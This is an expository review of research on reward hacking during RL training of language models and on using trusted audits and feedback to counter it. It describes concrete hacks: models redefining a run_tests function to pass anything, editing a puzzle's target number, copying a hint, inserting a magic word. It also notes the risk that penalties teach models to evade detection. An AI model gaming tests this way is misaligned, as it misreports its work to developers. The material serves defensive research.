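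Arunkumar and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more realistic task. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request by citing the features that mattered. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could work out the correct reasons exactly. One flawed checker rewarded explanations whose cited features were enough to determine the decision but didn't penalize irrelevant ones, so the policy learned to cite nearly every feature. In one run, the proxy reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With an exact checker, the true reward rose to about 0.87.

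Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each checker ranked the worse of two explanations higher, and whether it scored explanations too high or too low on average. For the same amount of ranking error reaching the updates, checkers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. True reward also ended below its starting point when the checker randomly misread each feature with a probability of 15%, which affected about 80% of outputs. When the researchers repeated the work on other software and models, checkers that scored too high again did more damage, but the size of the damage differed. The checker that ignored irrelevant features reduced true reward by 0.218 points in the original runs and by between 0.017 and 0.096 points in ten later runs.

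### Leaks that did little damage

Policies don't always learn to exploit a fixed flaw in their reward. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a coding model of 1.5 billion parameters on 250 Python tasks, using either the roughly three original tests per task or about 100 additional ones to compute the reward. Zhang chose the main comparison and its success criterion before collecting the data. About 15% of the programs rewarded by the original tests failed the additional ones. Training rewards were 8.4 percentage points higher with the original tests, but accuracy on new tasks was only 0.2 points lower, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the loss.

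The share of false passes also stayed flat over the 400 steps. The untrained model already made most of the same mistakes, and none looked like deliberate tricks. In the largest persistent source of false passes, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. One likely reason the share stayed flat is that these leaks had nothing in common. A wrong program that passes one task's tests doesn't help with another task, whereas "python" worked on every sum.

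Zhang examined all 2,821 false passes and found that only about 48% were wrong programs. Most of the others came from problems with the additional tests. The main results held for two other small models, but they may not hold for larger models or much longer training, which would give a policy more opportunity to find a general trick.

Some reward errors even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that a policy can get stuck on mediocre outputs if it produces them much more often than excellent ones. Suppose a policy gives a poor output (true reward 0) in 50% of attempts, a mediocre one (0.6) in 45%, and an excellent one (1) in 5%. The average reward is 0.32. In the simplest version of their model, training pushes each output in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.126 for the mediocre output and 0.034 for the excellent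 one. If a checker wrongly gives the mediocre output 0, its push becomes −0.023 and the excellent output's rises to 0.048. A trusted check that corrected this error would slow the policy's progress toward excellent outputs.

Shang and colleagues also prove that reward errors on sufficiently unlikely outputs hardly affect training. But in their bound, this probability threshold shrinks exponentially with training time, so a hack that is harmless in a short run may cause harm in a long one. Their proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact updates.

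### Why an average error rate can't set the trusted fraction

The proxy's error rate can be a misleading guide to how many outputs to check. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted near misses on either side of the right answer and made it accept them on one side only. This lowered the initial error rate, since the new checker accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but the policy ended up less accurate. A developer who set the trusted fraction by the error rate would have checked fewer outputs with the one-sided checker, even though it required more checking.

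The fraction needed also depends on how well the policy does without the hack. Suppose that it can either attempt a problem honestly, with a probability s of success, or use a hack that always passes the proxy. If the developer checks a random fraction p of outputs and gives caught hacks a reward of 0, the hack earns 1 − p on average and the honest attempt earns s. Honest work pays better only when p is greater than 1 − s. That means checking more than 10% of outputs if the policy solves 90% of such problems, but more than 80% if it solves 20%. The proxy's average error rate doesn't appear in this condition at all. (Larger penalties and better-chosen audits can lower the requirement.)

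If the policy can combine the trigger with a correct answer, far fewer checks may be enough. Egashira and colleagues tested this by using an accurate checker on some training steps and the flawed one on the rest. For the flaws that had caused a plateau, accurate rewards on one step in ten mostly repaired the damage. The policy usually kept using the trigger but learned to give correct answers too. For the flaw that had caused a collapse, accurate rewards on one step in ten only delayed the collapse, and preventing it took one step in two. In Zhang's study, by contrast, using the better tests for every reward improved accuracy on new tasks by only 0.2 points.

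## Can checking a fraction of outputs stop a policy from exploiting its proxy?

Checking a fraction of outputs can stop a policy from exploiting its proxy, at least in small models over short training runs, but random checks work poorly. In one coding environment, hacks still made up 36% to 56% of all the policy's outputs when a random third of the accepted outputs were audited. Auditing a fifth of the accepted outputs, chosen by how many outputs in each group had passed, almost eliminated hacking.

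Some arithmetic shows why random audits struggle. Suppose that an accepted output earns a, an ordinary failure earns b, and a hack that an audit catches earns c. If the developer audits a random fraction p of the accepted outputs, a hack earns (1 − p)a + pc on average. This is less than an ordinary failure earns only when

p > (a − b)/(a − c)

If a caught hack gets the same reward as any other failure (c = b), the right-hand side is 1, and hacking has a higher expected reward than failing at every audit rate below 100%. If the penalty is harsher, with c as far below b as a is above it (c = 2b − a), the developer has to audit more than half of the accepted outputs to give hacking a lower expected reward than failing. The table shows the thresholds when an accepted output gets a reward of 3.5 and a failure gets 0.5.

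| Reward for a caught hack | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (same as a failure) | No rate below 100% is enough |
| −0.25 | More than 80% |
| −2.5 (c = 2b − a) | More than 50% |
| −11.5 | More than 20% |

These figures are only illustrative, because GRPO compares a hack with the rest of its group. As before, the threshold is lower when honest attempts often succeed, and if half of the group's other outputs are correct, every threshold is halved. But a policy tends to hack on problems it can't solve, where honest attempts rarely succeed. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also cancel much of the effect of a larger penalty.

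### Two environments with a known hack

Li and colleagues tested audits in two environments that other researchers had built to study hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) introduced the first, in which a model solves LeetCode problems. The grader calls a function named run_tests and uses the model's version if its program defines one, so a program can pass by defining a run_tests that accepts anything. The trusted check is the problem's real test suite.

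The second environment comes from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The model must combine a few given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. It writes its answer in a solution file that also states the target, and a test file checks the answer against that file. If the model has to make 43 from 3, 5 and 8, it can write 8 × 5 + 3, or it can write 3 × 5 + 8 and change the target to 23. The trusted check compares the expression with the original numbers and target, so it is exact and takes almost no compute.

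Of eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained directly on the test file's results, only two learned to hack. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up hacking about 60% of the time, always by changing the target. More models learned to hack when they were first trained on 15,599 example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which were hacks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not hacked without these examples, then hacked in 96% of its answers.

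Li and colleagues wanted to see whether audits could reverse hacking that had already begun, so they started each run from a policy that hacked in about a quarter of its outputs.

| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
| Outputs per step | 16 for each of 16 problems | 8 for each of 32 problems |
| Hacks at the start | 24.2% | 25.4% |
| Reward for an accepted output | 3.5 | 1.2 |
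| Reward for an ordinary failure | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Main reward for a caught hack | −2.5 | −0.8 |
| Main audit rate | 33% of accepted outputs | 28% of accepted outputs |
| Further training | 40 steps | 40 steps |

Each comparison had a success measure and a decision rule that were fixed before it was run. The main comparisons used three random seeds, and many of the others used one.

### Which outputs to audit

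An audit is most useful in groups where few outputs pass, because an undetected hack has the largest advantage there. The table lists the advantages in a group of sixteen where the rest are ordinary failures.

| Accepted outputs in the group | Advantage of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 2.56 |
| 4 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0 |

Now suppose that four of the sixteen outputs are hacks, the other twelve are failures, and the developer audits all four hacks. Before the audit, the average reward is 1.25, so each hack is 2.25 above it and each failure 0.75 below. If a caught hack earns 0.5, all sixteen rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. If a caught hack earns −2.5, the average becomes −0.25. Each hack is now 2.25 below it and each failure 0.75 above, which reverses the original advantages. Li and colleagues call this the reflected penalty.

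With the reflected penalty, auditing a hack that is the only output to pass changes its advantage from +3.75 to −3.75. In a group with eight hacks, each audit changes an advantage from +0.97 to −0.97, so an audit of the lone hack changes the advantage by almost four times as much. If the policy hacks in all sixteen attempts, auditing all of them changes nothing, because the rewards are still equal.

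This suggests that the developer should sort the groups by number of accepted outputs and, starting with the group that has the fewest, audit every accepted output in each group until the budget runs out. Li and colleagues prove that, among rules that audit whole groups, use only these counts and apply a fixed penalty, this one leaves the least total advantage on hacks. The proof assumes that a check is worth no more in a group with more accepted outputs than in one with fewer. When they tested this assumption on snapshots from both environments, it held at least approximately.

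They compared this rule with random audits in LeetCode, using the reflected penalty and a budget of a third of the accepted outputs. The table gives the range across three seeds.

| Audited outputs | Hacks in the last ten steps | Trusted checks |
|---|---|---|
| None (one seed) | 53.4% | 0 |
| Random single outputs | 45.6–55.8% | About 2,650 |
| Random whole groups | 36.3–51.7% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Groups with the fewest accepted outputs | 0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |

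The failure of random audits fits the calculation, because the fraction they check, a third, is below the required half. Low-pass audits can succeed on the same budget because they check every accepted output in the groups where hacks gain the most. They also find more hacks, with 55% to 63% of checks catching one in the first five steps, compared with 44% to 46% of checks on random groups.

Low-pass audits used about half as many checks because the budget was a fraction of accepted outputs, so the number of checks fell as hacking did. They used about 1,300 checks, covering about 13% of the 10,240 outputs in a run. Li and colleagues ran the same comparison in Countdown-Code with one seed. Hacks made up 50.1% of late outputs with random groups and 0.08% with low-pass groups. The low-pass policy also solved 5.3 percentage points more of the held-out problems.

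In LeetCode, accuracy on new problems barely differed. The hack rate understates how often policies learned to define their own tests, because a program that does this but also solves the problem counts as correct. After random group audits, 84% to 95% of outputs defined their own tests, compared with less than 0.4% after low-pass audits. On the third of held-out problems that the starting model found easiest, policies trained with random audits used the trick 98.6% of the time, but only 1.9% of their programs were hacks. On the hardest third, they used it about as often, but 31.8% of their programs were hacks, so a developer who measured hacking only on easy problems would have missed most of it.

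### How large should the penalty be?

Targeting the audits better did not reduce hacking when a caught hack earned the same reward as a failure. Auditing the eight groups with the lowest pass rates at each LeetCode step left hacking late in training at 46.4%, no better than the 42.5% from auditing eight random groups. With the reflected penalty, the same targeted audits cut hacking to 0.04%.

The milder penalty only stopped the policy from learning from a caught group of hacks, while hacks in unaudited groups were still reinforced. Hacks also became harder to catch as hacking spread. The share of hacks in groups with at least twelve accepted outputs rose from about half to more than 80%, and low-pass groups then contained no more hacks than random groups.

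Auditing every accepted output didn't fully stop hacking either. When caught hacks earned the same reward as failures, the late hacking rate was 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% in three runs. A program that included its own tests still earned full reward if it also solved the problem, so training kept reinforcing the trick of including them. The reflected penalty eliminated hacks in all three full-audit runs and left the trick in at most 0.12% of outputs.

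By the simple calculation, a penalty larger than the reflected one should allow a lower audit rate. Dividing by the standard deviation largely prevents this. In a fully audited group of hacks and ordinary failures, a harsher penalty increases the gap between the two rewards and the standard deviation in the same proportion, so the advantages stay the same. If x is a hack's advantage in an unaudited group, it is −x in an audited one for any caught-hack reward below b. When the developer audits a random fraction p of such groups, the average is

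(1 − p)x − px = (1 − 2p)x

This is negative only if p is above one half, however large the penalty.

Two of the LeetCode experiments fit this result. Low-pass audits eliminated hacking in a single run with a mild penalty, a reward of −0.25 for a caught hack. With a severe penalty, a reward of −11.5, the simple threshold is 20%, but auditing a random 40% of groups failed to stop hacking in both runs.

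Auditing single outputs at the same 40% rate worked better with the severe penalty. Hacking stopped in one run and ended at 13.7% in the other. One caught hack with an extreme reward greatly increases the group's standard deviation, which shrinks the advantages of uncaught hacks but also the difference in advantage between correct and failed outputs. In a group of sixteen with one caught hack, as the penalty grows, the caught hack's advantage approaches −3.75 and every other output's approaches +0.25, whether it is correct or not. With a caught-hack reward of 0, single-output audits did slightly worse on average than whole-group audits, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

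Low-pass audits with the reflected penalty still worked when Li and colleagues cut the LeetCode budget to 20% of accepted outputs, which was about 8% of all outputs. Late hacking was 0.1% and 0.3% in two runs. At a 10% budget, it was 40.2% and 45.0%. Changing the penalty so that a caught hack earned a reward of −11.5 lowered hacking at the 10% budget to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20, but it climbed back to 10.2% by the last five steps. When they continued the run with a fresh optimizer, hacking reached 44.9% within ten steps.

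A different change, amplifying the effect of each audit, made the 10% budget work. At the starting checkpoint, a full audit would have shifted the total advantage on hacks 3.1 times as much as the 10% low-pass audits did. Li and colleagues therefore multiplied each audited group's change in advantages by 3.1. They did this after dividing by the standard deviation, which could otherwise have cancelled the increase. Late hacking fell to 0.04% with 456 checks, which covered about 4.5% of all outputs. This result comes from one run, and the 456 checks don't include the trusted labels used to find the multiplier.

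### Corrections that are right on average

Inverse-propensity weighting makes up for the unaudited hacks by dividing each correction by the probability of making it. A full audit would change a hack's reward by c − a, so if the developer audits with probability p, a caught hack gets

a + (c − a)/p

In Countdown-Code, a is 1.2, c is −0.8 and p is 0.28, so a caught hack gets −5.94. The 72% of hacks that aren't caught keep their 1.2. The average reward for a hack is 0.28 × (−5.94) + 0.72 × 1.2 = −0.8, which is what every hack would get in a full audit. This average no longer depends on the audit rate, so the threshold disappears.

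The cost of this method is noise. The standard deviation of a hack's reward is

(a − c)√((1 − p)/p)

With these numbers it is 3.2, although an accepted output and a failure differ by only 1 point. It would be 6 at an audit rate of 10% and about 20 at 1%. A single batch can therefore push the policy in the wrong direction even though the average is correct.

The noise also affects the other outputs in the group. Suppose that four of eight outputs are hacks, four are failures, and the audit catches one hack. The caught hack's reward of −5.94 lowers the group's average, which raises the advantage of each uncaught hack from +0.50 to +1.39. Over many groups this balances out, because sometimes the audit catches those hacks instead.

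A caught hack can offset the uncaught ones only if GRPO doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation. With the division, no output in a group of eight can have an advantage below −2.47, which isn't negative enough to offset the others. In a Countdown-Code run with the division, the hacking rate was still 19.1% late in training. Without the division, inverse-propensity weighting brought hacking below 1% in all three runs, using about as many checks as low-pass audits.

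But the policies it produced were worse at the task. On held-out problems, they were 6.1, 11.8 and 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those trained with low-pass audits. In the last two pairs of runs, they got about 41% and 45% correct instead of 52%. Letting the answers that hit the length limit continue to twice the length made only 9 of 1,779 correct, so the limit explains little of the gap. The missing division wasn't the cause either, since low-pass audits did slightly better without the division than with it.

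Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman proposed a less erratic correction in an October 2026 blog post on coding agents. As Li and colleagues describe it, the developer audits whole groups and corrects advantages instead of rewards:

1. Compute the group's advantages from the proxy rewards, including the division by the standard deviation.
2. With probability q, audit every accepted output in the group and compute the advantages again.
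3. Divide the change in each advantage by q, and add the result to the original advantage.

For the group of four hacks and four failures, a hack's advantage is +0.94 before an audit and −0.94 after one. With q at 0.28, a hack's corrected advantage is −5.75 in an audited group and stays at +0.94 in an unaudited one, which averages to −0.94. The average is correct because the correction comes after the division, and catching one hack can't raise the advantages of the other outputs in its group.

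Sakib and colleagues had studied how noisy such estimates are on fixed outputs, without training a model. When Li and colleagues trained with the correction in LeetCode, it nearly eliminated hacking in two runs and left a hacking rate of 3.4% in the third. It also worked at a budget of 10%, where 540 checks reduced the rate to 0.8%. In Countdown-Code it reduced hacking to between 0.35% and 2.19%, but again lowered accuracy.

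| Countdown-Code method | Trusted checks | Held-out accuracy relative to low-pass audits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pass audits | 1,393–1,403 | – |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 1,225–1,355 | 6.1 to 11.8 points lower |
| Group-level correction | 1,429 (first run) | 8.0 to 11.5 points lower |
| Group-level correction, more audits in low-pass groups (one run) | 1,498 | 1.2 points lower |
| Full audit | 4,931–5,089 | From 2.2 points lower to 2.1 points higher |

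The full audit makes the same average update as the group-level correction, but without the randomness from choosing which groups to audit. Its accuracy stayed within about two points of that of low-pass audits, so the average update did not cause the loss. When Li and colleagues kept the same correction but audited groups with few accepted outputs more often, most of the lost accuracy returned. They chose the new audit probabilities using 5,250 trusted labels, which are not in the table and number more than three times the training budget.

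They could not identify which part of the randomness did the harm. One possible cause is that training doesn't average updates exactly. It clips large gradients and rescales each step according to recent ones, so a few very large corrections and many missing ones may not have the same overall effect as a full audit. Low-pass audits bias the average update because they ignore hacks in high-pass groups, but their updates are less noisy. As with the weighted averages of trusted and proxy labels, accepting some bias can be worthwhile when the unbiased alternative is noisy enough.

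### Correcting the gradient instead of the rewards

Moya and colleagues showed that the training record alone can't guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct outputs. They then proposed a correction that uses audits and leaves the proxy rewards unchanged. It works on the gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters most increases a quantity. Let g be the gradient of the acceptance rate and h the gradient of the hack rate. If the proxy accepts every correct output, accepted outputs are either correct or hacks, so the gradient of the correct rate is g − h.

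Moving the parameters directly against h reduces hacks, but it can also reduce acceptance. Suppose the model has two parameters, with g = (1, 0) and h = (0.6, 0.8). A small step of size ε against h lowers the hack rate by ε and acceptance by 0.6ε, so the correct rate rises by only 0.4ε. *Projected audit correction* first removes the part of h that points along g, which leaves (0, 0.8). Moving the parameters by −ε times this remainder leaves acceptance unchanged, lowers the hack rate by 0.64ε, and raises the correct rate by the same amount.

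The developer can't compute h without knowing which outputs are hacks, so the method estimates h from the audited hacks, dividing each one's contribution by its probability of being audited. The estimate is correct on average, but a low audit rate makes it noisy too.

Moya and colleagues prove that the correction reduces hacks and increases correct outputs when the audits cover every hack the policy produces and the correction outweighs the proxy's pressure towards hacks. If D is an upper limit on that pressure and S is the strength of the correction, then in the long run hacks make up at most D/(4S) of accepted outputs, which is 5% when S is five times D. Partial audits can also work if the audited hacks give roughly the same direction as all the hacks together. The proof assumes exact gradients and continuous training, and the correction has to stay strong enough as the policy changes.

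They tested it on Qwen2-0.5B, a model with only half a billion parameters. Each prompt gave a rule for replacing each of six digits with two others, so the answer had twelve digits. The proxy checked only the last two. The prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits and mistakes among the first ten, so copying the hint was a hack. The starting model was correct 30.5% of the time and hacked 39.1%. Each run generated 320 outputs, and the table gives average accuracy on test problems across five runs.

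| Share of accepted outputs audited | Correct with projection | Correct without projection |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 25% | 95.2% | 96.1% |
| 50% | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| 100% | 97.2% | 98.4% |

Without audits, the proxy accepted 99.4% of outputs, and nearly all of them were hacks. Auditing a quarter of accepted outputs prevented this, with an average of 72 checks per run. With projection, accuracy was slightly lower at an audit rate of 50% than at 25%, but results varied too much between runs for the difference to mean much.

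The projection sped up learning but didn't improve the final result. With full audits, accuracy on a separate set of problems after five rounds was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without it.

The task suited sparse audits because there was essentially one kind of hack, so each instance the audits caught showed how to reduce the others. The correction step was also at least as large as the ordinary training step, however many hacks the audits had found, so a caught hack could have a large effect even when audits were rare. In a simpler experiment, Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network with a fixed set of audited outputs, and many hacks remained when that set covered only a small fraction of them.

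The method did much worse when Li and colleagues tried it in Countdown-Code. The original version ruined the policy in one step. With a version adapted to their optimizer and 28% of accepted outputs audited, late hacking reached 64.8%, compared with 15.2% without the projection. Ordinary GRPO steps still reinforce hacks under this method, and the projection removes any part of the correction that directly opposes those steps. If hacking is a policy's main way to earn more reward, g and h point in similar directions and little of the correction remains. This was a single run of a rival method, and the proof does not cover the adapted version.

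### Will a given audit rate be enough?

A developer can get some idea before training of whether an audit plan will prevent hacking. Li and colleagues sampled outputs for about 1,000 problems from each starting policy and calculated the total advantage that hacks would have under a given plan. They predicted that hacking would fall below 2% if the total was negative and stay at 10% or more if it was positive. The prediction was right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it in advance. The other three of those 16 ended between 2% and 10%. The calculation requires trusted labels for the sampled outputs, and they didn't compare it with a simpler method.

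The size of the total was less informative than its sign. In LeetCode, a more elaborate rule that audited parts of groups made the total more negative than low-pass audits did, but it left more hacking. The total also led to a wrong prediction for the run with the severe penalty and the 10% budget. Li and colleagues recalculated it after step 40 and predicted that hacking would stay below 10%, but hacking rose to about 40%.

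The required audit rate also seems to depend on when auditing starts, and starting early is safer than waiting until hacking is obvious. With a 20% budget, low-pass audits stopped hacking when they began at step 80 of the original LeetCode run, but late hacking was 31.3% when they began at step 120. This is only one run, but it fits the advantage table, because low-pass audits reach hacks in groups with many accepted outputs last.

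Better selection could reduce the number of checks further. In Countdown-Code, an idealised rule with advance information about which outputs were hacks matched low-pass audits with 648 checks instead of 1,403. Developers could not use that rule in practice, but a good predictor of hacks might achieve part of the reduction. Li and colleagues also tried dropping the unaudited groups from training. This stopped hacking, and the resulting policy matched the low-pass policy's accuracy on training problems, but 34.4% of its answers to held-out problems gave no result, almost always because they hit the length limit.

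The evidence comes from models with at most 4 billion parameters, and all but one of the runs ended within 40 steps after auditing began. Li and colleagues continued the other run for longer, and hacking returned. Each environment also had one dominant trick, which the policy already used when auditing began. A larger model in a longer run could find a second trick after audits had suppressed the first.

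The trusted checks were also automatic, fast and reliable. The LeetCode run with the fewest checks still used 456 over only 40 training steps, which would take an engineer 76 hours at ten minutes per check. Wong and colleagues warn that penalising detected hacks could teach a model to evade detection, which becomes a concern when the trusted check misses some hacks.

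## Is trusted feedback better spent on repairing the proxy?

Trusted feedback is often more effective when developers use it to repair the proxy than when they train the policy on it directly, provided that the proxy is a model that can learn from the feedback and that new labels are collected as the policy changes. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) reports that this approach matched direct training on expert scores on two writing tasks, with between a tenth and a third as many expert gradings.

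An audit corrects the reward of one output. If the developer uses the same trusted label to retrain the proxy, the correction can carry over to thousands of similar outputs, including some the policy hasn't written yet. The developer can also use trusted labels to filter out unreliable proxy rewards or to choose between several proxies. But a retrained proxy may generalise wrongly, and its new mistake then affects thousands of outputs too.

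### How much trusted data does a proxy need?

Much of the research on repairing proxies comes from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict which output they prefer, and the policy trains against the reward model. The human comparisons are the trusted labels, and the reward model is the proxy.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can train against such a proxy before its outputs get worse. They needed more comparisons than they could afford to buy from people, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of the human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, on those labels. When a policy trained against one of these proxies, its trusted score rose,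 peaked and then fell. The curve for reinforcement learning was close to

R = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain in trusted score and d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting model. The peak comes where log d = α/β − 1, so it is very sensitive to β, which reflects how badly the proxy misleads the policy as it moves away from the start. If α/β is 3, the peak is at a d of 7.4. Reducing β by 10% moves it to 10.3.

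With more trusted data, the trusted score peaked higher and then declined less. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the trusted score substantially. Going over the same comparisons four times made no difference, because the small datasets didn't contain enough information.

Beyond that threshold, the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analysed a developer who buys M comparisons without knowing in advance which outputs are good. If the quality of outputs follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ, the possible gain is at most about

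σ√(2 log M)

M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and the best of 2M random draws from a normal distribution is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the limit by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model as the judge. The formula fitted the peak trusted scores closely. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain. Growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted much worse. They conclude that a developer should let the policy's KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their limit applies to comparisons chosen in advance, and they leave open how much a developer could gain by choosing new ones during training.

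### Rounds of fresh labels

A reward model learns from the initial policy's outputs, which are mostly low quality, so its scores become less reliable as the policy improves. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to favour length, and the policy will then write answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the usual response, used by several groups since 2020, which is to collect new human labels on the updated policy's outputs, retrain the reward model, and continue training the policy. This works but is slow and expensive.

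Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If a policy covers the distance d in k rounds of d/k, with a new reward model for each, the total gain is

k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The last term is the benefit of the extra rounds. Compared with one round, ten rounds add 2.3βd and a hundred add 4.6βd. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. If they did, and each round stopped at its peak, every round would add as much as the first.

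*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of iterated RLHF with a small, 410-million-parameter policy, collecting new labels on 1,000 instructions each time. Over-optimisation became milder each round but never disappeared, and most methods gained little after the third round. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest labels or a fixed-size sample.

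Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of starting each round. Restarting the policy from its original checkpoint was the most reliable, but it discarded earlier progress. Policies that continued from a later checkpoint often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. A better proxy doesn't necessarily undo what the policy learned from a worse one, so it matters when the developer stops to collect labels.

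### Expert feedback on two hard-to-check tasks

Ye and Benton studied how few expert judgements a policy needs when no automatic check exists. In the first task, the policy was Qwen3-8B, which wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the second, it was Claude Haiku 4.5, which planned the best first experiment for a research proposal in AI alignment. A stronger model stood in for the human expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. It critiqued each output in detail, then gave it a score out of 100. The proxy was a copy of the same model as the policy, so it was a much weaker judge than the expert.

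Training directly on the expert's scores, with on the order of 100,000 gradings, raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for plans. Ye and Benton treated these gains as the maximum and measured the *performance gap recovered*, the share of them that a method using fewer expert scores achieves. Training against the proxy with the expert's grading instructions recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for plans before over-optimisation began. This baseline still used the expert's scores to decide when to stop training.

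The full method repeats four steps:

1. Train the policy against the current proxy.
2. Stop when the expert's scores start to fall or, with the more robust fine-tuned proxies, after a fixed number of steps.
3. Sample new outputs from the current policy and have the expert grade them.
4. Use the gradings to update the proxy, then continue training.

In one version, the update changes only the proxy's prompt. The strong model reads ten outputs with the expert's and the proxy's gradings of each, then writes a rubric to make the proxy grade more like the expert. For stories, Ye and Benton generated 20 rubrics, tested them on 800 expert-graded outputs, and averaged the scores from the best three. The expert also graded 100 outputs at regular intervals to check for over-optimisation. Most of the expert's work therefore went into measuring the proxy rather than improving it.

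The other version fine-tunes the proxy to reproduce the expert's whole critique as well as the score. The table shows the share of the gap recovered and the reduction in expert gradings compared with direct training.

| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original proxy | 8% | 39% |
| Rewritten rubrics | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer gradings | About 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, fewest gradings | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
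| Fine-tuning, most gradings | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rubrics helped with stories, but almost all the gain came in the first round. With plans, they did no better than the original proxy, perhaps because Haiku 4.5 was already a fairly good judge. Showing the proxy a few complete examples of expert grading generally worked worse than a rubric. Choosing outputs on which the proxy's scores varied most, or on which it disagreed most with the expert, was no better than choosing at random.

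Fine-tuning needed more gradings but repaired the proxy more thoroughly. In the version with the fewest gradings, the expert graded 3,000 stories at the start and another 1,500 after every 500 training steps. The policy wrote 32,000 stories in those 500 steps, so there was about one new grading for every 21 stories. The initial batch had to be large because fine-tuning on a small number of critiques made the proxy agree less with the expert. At ten minutes per story, a human expert would need 500 hours to grade that batch.

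The written critiques seem to have been essential. When Ye and Benton trained a proxy only on the expert's scores, using as much data as the largest fine-tuning run, over-optimisation began within 200 steps in every round. A proxy trained on the critiques without the scores recovered about 80% of the gap. But the score-only proxy also gave its score without first writing an assessment, so the critiques may not explain the whole difference.

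These results come from one or two runs per method. The expert was a language model, so its judgements may have been easier for another language model to imitate than a person's.

### When does training on the proxy raise the trusted reward?

Ye and Benton give an approximate condition. Suppose that a small training step changes each output's probability in proportion to its current probability and its proxy advantage. The average trusted reward then changes by about

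η × average of (proxy advantage × trusted advantage)

where η is the size of the step. The trusted reward rises if the two advantages are positively correlated and falls if they are negatively correlated. The table shows four stories from early in training and four from later on, with the same proxy advantages each time.

| Story | Proxy advantage | Expert advantage, early | Expert advantage, later |
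|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +15 | +6 | −9 |
| 2 | +5 | +4 | +5 |
| 3 | −5 | −2 | +3 |
| 4 | −15 | −8 | +1 |
| Average product | | +60 | −35 |

In the later group, the proxy gives its highest score to the story that the expert rates lowest. Training on the proxy lowers the expert's average score, even though both the expert and the proxy rate story 2 above average.

For random errors, this condition reduces to the earlier one. If a share m of outputs is correct, the average product is Jm(1 − m), which is positive whenever Youden's index J is positive.

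In Ye and Benton's runs, the correlation fell as training continued, and it fell faster for proxies that were easier to over-optimise. One cause is that the policy's outputs move away from the examples the proxy was trained on. Another is that training removes the differences between outputs that the proxy judges correctly. Once every story is coherent and the right length, those qualities no longer separate good stories from bad ones, so more of the remaining variation in the proxy's scores comes from its errors. New labels restored the correlation, but it soon fell again for a score-only proxy.

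A high correlation at the start doesn't guarantee a good result. Egashira and colleagues' policy collapsed when trained against a checker that accepted correct answers and any answer containing "python". If a policy starts with 20% of its answers right and the word in 2% of its wrong ones, that checker's verdicts have a 0.95 correlation with the correct ones. The approximation treats each output's probability separately, but a network that learns from a few answers containing the word becomes more likely to use it everywhere.

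Ye and Benton found that their approximation was also too optimistic, usually predicting an increase even when the expert's scores were falling. They suspect that sudden failures, such as incoherent or overlong stories, are part of the reason. The correlation was more useful for choosing between similar proxies, since rubrics that started with a higher correlation usually led to better policies. Measuring it accurately takes about 1,000 expert gradings, which any comparison of methods has to count.

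### Proxies made from the model's own answers

When a developer has answers to only a few problems, the policy can supply a proxy for the rest. In majority voting, the policy answers each problem several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. Other methods reward answers that the policy gives with high confidence.

Rewarding the most common answer fails when that answer is wrong. Suppose that four of eight attempts give 12, two give the correct answer of 15, and two give something else. Each 12 gets a reward of 1 and an advantage of +0.5, while each 15 gets a reward of 0 and an advantage of −0.5. Training makes 12 more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. Once all eight attempts give 12, every advantage is zero and the training signal can't correct the mistake.

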